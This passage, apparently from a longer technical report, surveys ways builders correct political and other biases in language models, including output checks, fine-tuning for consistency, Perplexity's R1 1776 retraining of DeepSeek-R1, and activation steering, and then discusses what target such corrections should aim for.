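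A builder who rents a model can also reduce a distortion by changing the model's input. The digest could hide outlets' names, or move the paragraph with the objection to the top. Hiding names removes only part of a source preference, and it also removes useful evidence when an outlet's name indicates its reliability. In a RAG application, the builder can offset the model's slant by using an embedder biased in the opposite direction or by choosing documents with FARO, but either correction is fitted to one model and may need redoing when the model changes.

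### Checking the output and combining models

The builder can have a second model check each summary against its article and request a new draft if the article contains an objection and the summary doesn't. This adds at least one model call per article. The check fails when the second model has the same habit as the first and doesn't recognise the petition as important. It can also overcorrect by forcing a trivial complaint into the summary. For overconfidence, a second model can rewrite the hedges, as RALC does, if the builder has enough past answers marked right or wrong.

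In a more expensive design, two backbones each write a draft and a third model merges them. Backbones A and B from the earlier example leave out an available objection 50% and 20% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both drafts lack the objection in 10% of cases, so a third model that kept every objection it was given would halve B's rate. If the omissions have a correlation of 0.25, both drafts lack the objection in 15% of cases. At 0.5, the highest correlation possible with these rates, that rises to 20%, and the builder is paying for three models to do no better than B alone.

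There is little evidence on whether combining models corrects slant. *Uncovering Biases with Reflective Large Language Models* (2024) rated the bias of news articles using EVINCE, a method in which language models argue from opposing positions to produce a joint rating. For one article about a Republican scandal, the Democratic rater gave a 3, the Republican rater gave a 5, and the joint rating was 5. A joint rating that matches one side's doesn't show that the debate reached a neutral answer. The paper also tested how well models detect bias in existing articles, which is easier than writing a balanced one.

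### Replacing the model or keeping an old version

Replacing the foundation model can remove a habit, but the new model brings its own, and the builder has to rework the prompt. The improvement may also hold in only one language. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), GPT-4o labelled 5.00% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Simplified Chinese as anti-American, 2.42% in Traditional Chinese and 0.42% in English. It labelled none of o3-mini-high's answers as anti-American in any of the three, but GPT-4o and o3-mini-high are both OpenAI models.

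Switching to an American model may not remove all of the slant. Fortune (2026) reports a similar language gap in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which gave answers friendlier to Beijing when asked in Chinese. It also reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, in which models from four American companies were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech.

Staying on one version of the model keeps an update from introducing a new distortion. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, used data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai on how DeepSeek's models answered 50 sensitive questions. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 gave complete answers to 52% in December 2024, the original R1 to 30% in January 2025, and R1-0528, released that May, to 2%, or one question. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1, so a builder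 who tested only in English would have seen an improvement.

Anyone who had downloaded the original R1 could keep using it. A builder who rents a model can keep using an old version only while the provider still offers it, and one who relies on Apple's on-device model can't keep an old version at all. An old version also lacks later improvements and keeps the habits it already had.

### Fine-tuning for equal treatment

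Fine-tuning can change a habit throughout the model's output, but the model will learn exactly what the training rewards. Removing biased facts from answers about political news, for example, also removed most of the neutral ones. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to address this problem.

In one evaluation, models received the same request about subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge model scored whether the two answers used similar framing (*sentiment consistency*) and how directly each answer helped (*helpfulness consistency*). A model can do well on either score alone without being fair, since one that hedges every answer frames both sides alike but helps nobody, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks is helpful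 but slanted in each answer.

The training therefore used both aims. For prompts about framing, the reward was

*r* = *r*_balance · *r*_help.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer for each topic. The balance reward, *r*_balance, was highest for a response midway between them. The helpfulness reward, *r*_help, was small for noncommittal responses and zero for broken output. The two were multiplied, so an empty response received little or no reward even if it was perfectly balanced.

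Phan and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3-14B to make its sentiment and helpfulness more consistent, using only about 500 prompts for each aim. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3% on the same measures. In a separate test, the trained model also moved closer to valuing people of different races equally. That change was welcome, but it shows that such training can change behaviour well outside its subject, and other side effects might be unwelcome.

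These scores depend heavily on other models. Gemini's judgments of what counts as left and right set the midpoint, and the judge in the final evaluation was GPT-5.5, whose own answers were far from consistent by the same measure. Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order, which helps, but all the judges could miss the same problems. The name "helpfulness consistency" is also slightly misleading, because the score averages the helpfulness of individual answers. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as one that half-helps both. At 95.1%, though, the trained model must have helped both sides most of the time.

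### Undoing a choice made upstream

A builder who fine-tunes starts from features that the base model's developer shaped. Hopkins and colleagues examined the effect of this in the second case study of *AI Supply Chains*, in which a developer trains a base model to meet one standard of fairness and a builder then fine-tunes it with different priorities.

In their mathematical version, the base model computes a fixed set of features, and fine-tuning learns a new set of weights **r** for combining them. They derived the relation

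(ε_v / ε_p) · *c*₁ ≤ ‖**r**‖ ≤ η_v · *c*₂.

ε_p is the limit on how strongly the base model's predictions depend on the characteristic its developer protected, say race, and ε_v is the same limit for the fine-tuned model. η_v is the limit for the characteristic that the builder wants to protect, say sex. ‖**r**‖ is the size of the new weights, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on the features, the weights and the types of fairness.

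The builder can undo the developer's protection by letting ε_v grow. That raises the minimum size of the weights, and the right-hand side then requires a larger η_v, so the model becomes less fair by the builder's own standard. Doubling ε_v would double the lowest η_v the builder could reach if *c*₁ and *c*₂ stayed the same, but they generally don't, so the formula gives only the direction of the trade-off, not its size.

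The experiment used ResNet18, a small image classifier, and Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The model had to identify the type of bird, and the background stood in for a sensitive characteristic such as race. The researchers made water birds on water 40% of the pictures and each of the other three combinations 20%, so a model could gain accuracy by relying on the background. They used about 60% of the pictures to train the base model and 20% for fine-tuning, and held back 10% to test each.

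Both stages minimised

classification error + α · unfairness.

A larger α puts more weight on fairness, which the researchers defined in three ways. *Demographic parity* requires the model to label the same share of pictures as water birds on both backgrounds. *Equal false-positive rates* requires it to mislabel land birds as water birds at the same rate on both. *Equalised odds* adds the requirement that it correctly label water birds at the same rate on both. The researchers varied α from 0 to 25.6 in each stage and repeated the base training with 20 random seeds, training more than 10,000 models in all. Fine-tuning changed only the model's final layer.

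In the study, the more heavily a base model's developer had weighted fairness, the lower the best accuracy a builder could reach at each level of unfairness. The developer's choice of fairness definition affected the range of possible results more than the builder's did. Builders gained no consistent advantage from using the same definition as the developer. The size of these effects appears only in graphs.

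The result explains how a builder can remove a property inherited from the base model and still be left with some of the harm it caused. But fine-tuning changed only the last layer, so the builder in this experiment couldn't repair the features underneath. Full fine-tuning or an adapter might remove more of the property's effect. The largest fairness penalties may also have damaged the base model's features generally. The experiment didn't compare them with an equally heavy penalty unrelated to fairness, so this can't be ruled out. Hopkins and colleagues don't conclude that developers should avoid fairness training, since leaving it out is also a choice that shapes what builders can do.

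### Perplexity's R1 1776

The best-known attempt to correct an inherited habit in a large model began in February 2025. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use DeepSeek-R1, but according to eWeek, its team wrote that it could not make use of R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". The company fine-tuned R1 and released the result as R1 1776. The page that accompanies the weights, *R1 1776*, describes the aim as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship and providing "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

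*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity made the training data. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the company built a classifier to recognise them in several languages. Perplexity used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts, excluding any that contained personal information. It paired each prompt with a factual answer that imitated R1's usual step-by-step reasoning, then trained R1 on the pairs.

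Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages, with people and AI models judging the answers. The judges rated none of its answers as censored, compared with about 85% of the original model's. The two models scored nearly the same on four benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and language. The largest difference was on a competition maths test, where R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original scored 80.96%.

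The 85% figure depends on the questions and the judges. The same evaluation rated about 73% of DeepSeek-V3's answers as censored, but Naseh and colleagues found a rate of only 13.4% for V3 on questions they had selected because R1 censored them.

Outside tests gave mixed results. China Media Project (2025) tried Perplexity's free version in March 2025 and found its English answers more nuanced but its Chinese answers largely unaltered. When asked about Taiwan in Chinese, the model still replied that the island had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. In another test, described in BusinessGhana, a developer put 50 politically sensitive requests to several models, and R1 1776 refused many of those phrased in Chinese.

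*Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which Microsoft published in April, describes a test with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocked. R1 1776 answered 99.1% of the prompts.

Part of the explanation may be how Perplexity ran the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in two forms, one with full-precision weights and one *quantised*, meaning that each weight was stored with fewer bits to save memory. The quantised version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the full-precision version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but served the quantised one to customers, a problem that it had fixed by April 8, 2025.

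The March tests came before that date, so they may have measured the quantised model, though it is unclear which version the free service ran. Either way, users got a different model from the one the builder tested. A builder should run the final test on the exact version users will get, in every language the application supports.

It is harder to establish whether Perplexity's own framing entered the model. The model's name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence, and the training topics were all ones that the Chinese government censors. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity did not disclose where its replacement answers came from. If another language model wrote them, that model's habits could have entered as well.

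In one of Microsoft's examples, the models were asked for the pros and cons of population control. The original R1 praised the Chinese government's policies and listed no cons. R1 1776 listed both, and gave China's one-child policy as an example of misuse by authoritarian regimes. Its answer is much more informative and the example is relevant, but the question didn't ask for criticism of China. That is a small hint of a slant, though a single answer can't show a general one, and none of these tests measured whether R1 1776 had become more favourable to American positions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* sensibly concludes that R1's censorship wasn't permanent, but that it wasn't covering a neutral model either.

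Microsoft openly built its own values into MAI-DS-R1, its version of R1. Hassan and colleagues trained it on about 350,000 examples on blocked topics and 110,000 on safety. It answered 99.3% of the blocked prompts and, by Microsoft's measure, produced less than half as much harmful content as either R1 or R1 1776. It also declined to give a song's full lyrics, citing copyright, while the other two models supplied them. Its satisfaction scores on the blocked topics were 1.3 times R1 1776's, probably because R1 1776 often gave formulaic answers that were factual but less relevant. An internal Microsoft model assigned those scores, so they are weaker evidence than the response rates.

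Retraining also commits a builder to upkeep. The *Microsoft AI* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace where builders rent models, shows that no provider there has served MAI-DS-R1 since December 12, 2025, less than eight months after its release. A builder who depended on it would have had to host the weights or find another supplier. Some companies do not retrain at all. China Media Project found no sign that Nvidia had retrained the R1 it offered to businesses, and Nvidia's product information described trustworthy AI as a responsibility it shared with developers.

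### Adjusting the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. *Activation steering* changes these numbers while the model is running, without retraining. Researchers look for a direction *v* in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as partisanship or confidence, and then add or subtract it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

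Here *h* is the original activation, *h*′ is the changed one and α sets the strength of the change. Removing the trait's direction *v* entirely means subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it. A builder can do this only with a model whose weights they can run, and only if the trait has such a direction.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a partisan direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18 of 32, she found a direction on which a random Republican's tweet scored higher than a random Democrat's 94.5% of the time. She then removed or amplified this direction while the model completed 150 political prompts.

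Removing the direction gave mixed results. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biographical description, but it still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care, a recognisably conservative framing, and leaned left on repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that partisanship may also be carried by other directions or may reappear in later layers. Her five side-by-side examples don't include the unaltered model's completions, so they don't show how much the removal changed.

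Amplification caused a worse problem. Even at the lowest strength, the model invented a quotation from a Republican congressman and a specific estimate of a tax increase. Some of Tam's examples also don't fit her description of the shifts as systematic and predictable. Pushing the model to the right made it cite medical groups opposed to repealing Obamacare, and pushing it to the left made it attribute an attack on expanding the Supreme Court to Barack Obama.

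Builders can also easily steer too hard. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), researchers had a Llama model predict how 200 people in a 2020 American election survey had voted. Without steering, it predicted that 58% chose the Democrat, which matched the voters' own reports. The researchers then steered it along a direction that separated white voters from Black, Hispanic and Asian ones. At strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the predicted Democratic share rose to 65%, 73%, 99% and 100%, and the higher strengths made the answers less fluent. Because steering on ethnicity also changed the predicted vote, a builder who steers one trait needs to measure others.

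Researchers have tried to limit such overcorrection. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) derived steering directions from pairs of opposing political statements and compared directions from single layers with a weighted combination of several. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, made the strength depend on how sure the model is:

γ = γ_max · (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 0 to 1. When the model is certain, it gets the full correction, and when every option is equally likely, it gets none. They also aligned the directions across languages, because a direction found in English may not mean the same thing in Urdu.

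This reduced political leaning clearly in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model and moderately in Mistral 7B, so the settings for one model may not suit another. One weakness of the formula is that a model can be certain of a statement because it is true, not because it is slanted. Nadeem and colleagues measured answer quality by length, coherence and variety of words, none of which would have detected the invented quotations that Tam found.

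Confidence may be a better target for steering, because researchers can check the result against whether the model's answers are right. Miao and Ungar found their confidence direction by comparing activations within the same question, to keep the question's difficulty and topic out of it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced overconfidence to a small set of components inside the models it tested. Subtracting an overconfidence direction from those components brought a small Llama model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy on two sets of factual questions.

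Lowering all confidence by the same amount would also reduce the model's confidence in its correct answers. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) therefore makes the intervention depend on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations.

### How the results compare

The studies used different measures, so the numbers show what each remedy did to one particular problem and don't rank the remedies.

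| Remedy | Study | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General instruction | Sivakumar and colleagues | Average occupational bias in Llama 3 8B fell only from 27.8 to 25.8 points |
| Choosing documents | Zhao and colleagues | Measured bias came within 0.1 of zero in 17 of 24 settings |
| Masking source names | Song and colleagues | Preferred sources scored 5.8 points lower with names hidden |
| Rewriting hedges | Yeh and colleagues | Calibration error in the wording fell 45% to 59%, using 20 answers per question |
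| Replacing the model | AI Forensics | Unsupported links fell from 15% to 6% with Gemma in place of Apple's model |
| Training against biased facts | *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* | The biased share of Qwen2 7B's answers fell from 10.0% to 2.4%, but coverage of neutral facts fell by 33.4 points |
| Training for consistency | Phan and colleagues | Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness rose too |
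| Retraining on censored topics | *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* | Censored answers fell from about 85% to none in Perplexity's own test |
| Steering confidence | Miao and Ungar | Calibration improved four to seven times in three small models |
| Steering predicted votes | *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* | The Democratic share went from 58% to as high as 100% |

Remedies that need training data or access to the weights produced the largest improvements, but the studies of them also had more ways to go wrong unnoticed. For the digest, it makes sense to try a specific instruction first, then an output check, and to retrain only if both fail on new articles. If backbone B costs about the same as A, switching to it may be simpler than any of these.

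### What should the correction aim for?

A builder correcting a distortion needs a specific target, and "less biased" is too vague. For a summariser, the obvious target is the source's own balance. Readers open a summary to learn what the article says, and the builder can check the summary against the text without taking a side on the issue. This target is weakest when the source is slanted. A faithful summary of a council's press release will repeat the council's case, and the reader may not realise that the source was a press release. The builder can deal with this by naming the source or adding another article, which is more honest than having the model supply a balance that the original lacked.

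Equal treatment of opposing sides is a suitable standard for applications that write about a dispute instead of summarising one text. Phan and colleagues argue that a strong opinion isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who dislikes all animals equally isn't biased against cats, but demanding proof from only one side of a debate does show bias. This standard lets a builder test for slant without deciding who is right. Someone still has to decide which subjects are counterparts, though. Phan and colleagues paired Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism, and a critic could object to either pairing. The standard also fails when the evidence favours one side, since equal scepticism towards a well-tested vaccine and an untested cure would mislead readers.

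In those cases expert consensus is the better target. A builder can compare answers with medical guidelines or a scientific review, and the term "truth-seeking" in the American procurement rules also supports this approach. Experts can be wrong or disagree, and their agreement on facts doesn't settle questions of value. An economist might estimate how much closing Mill Lane would save and assess whether shorter hours caused the fall in visits, but economic expertise can't settle whether £400,000 is worth more than a library.

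People disagree strongly about this target when the distortion is political. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest will necessarily lean left, so treating the lean as a fault conflicts with the purpose of the training. That argument depends on what counts as harm, which left and right dispute. The paper also cites evidence that models lean left on some topics and right on others, which makes a single explanation or correction less plausible.

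The last option is to let users choose. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* welcomes Perplexity's work as an effort to make a model reflect the user's values instead of its developer's. Giving users the choice respects differences that no builder can settle, and it may suit matters of emphasis, such as whether costs or public reaction come first. Tam worries that models already infer a user's politics and reflect them back, so that people who ask the same question get different answers without knowing it. A setting that readers can see and change avoids this secrecy, but it could still leave a reader who supports the closure unaware of the petition.

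A builder can set different targets for different parts of an application. The digest's summaries could follow their articles. Its search box could follow expert evidence on factual questions and treat the sides equally on whether the library should close. Readers could choose the order and length, as long as no setting removed the main objection. The builder would have to write these rules down before choosing a remedy, because an output check or a set of training examples will enforce some target even if nobody has chosen one.
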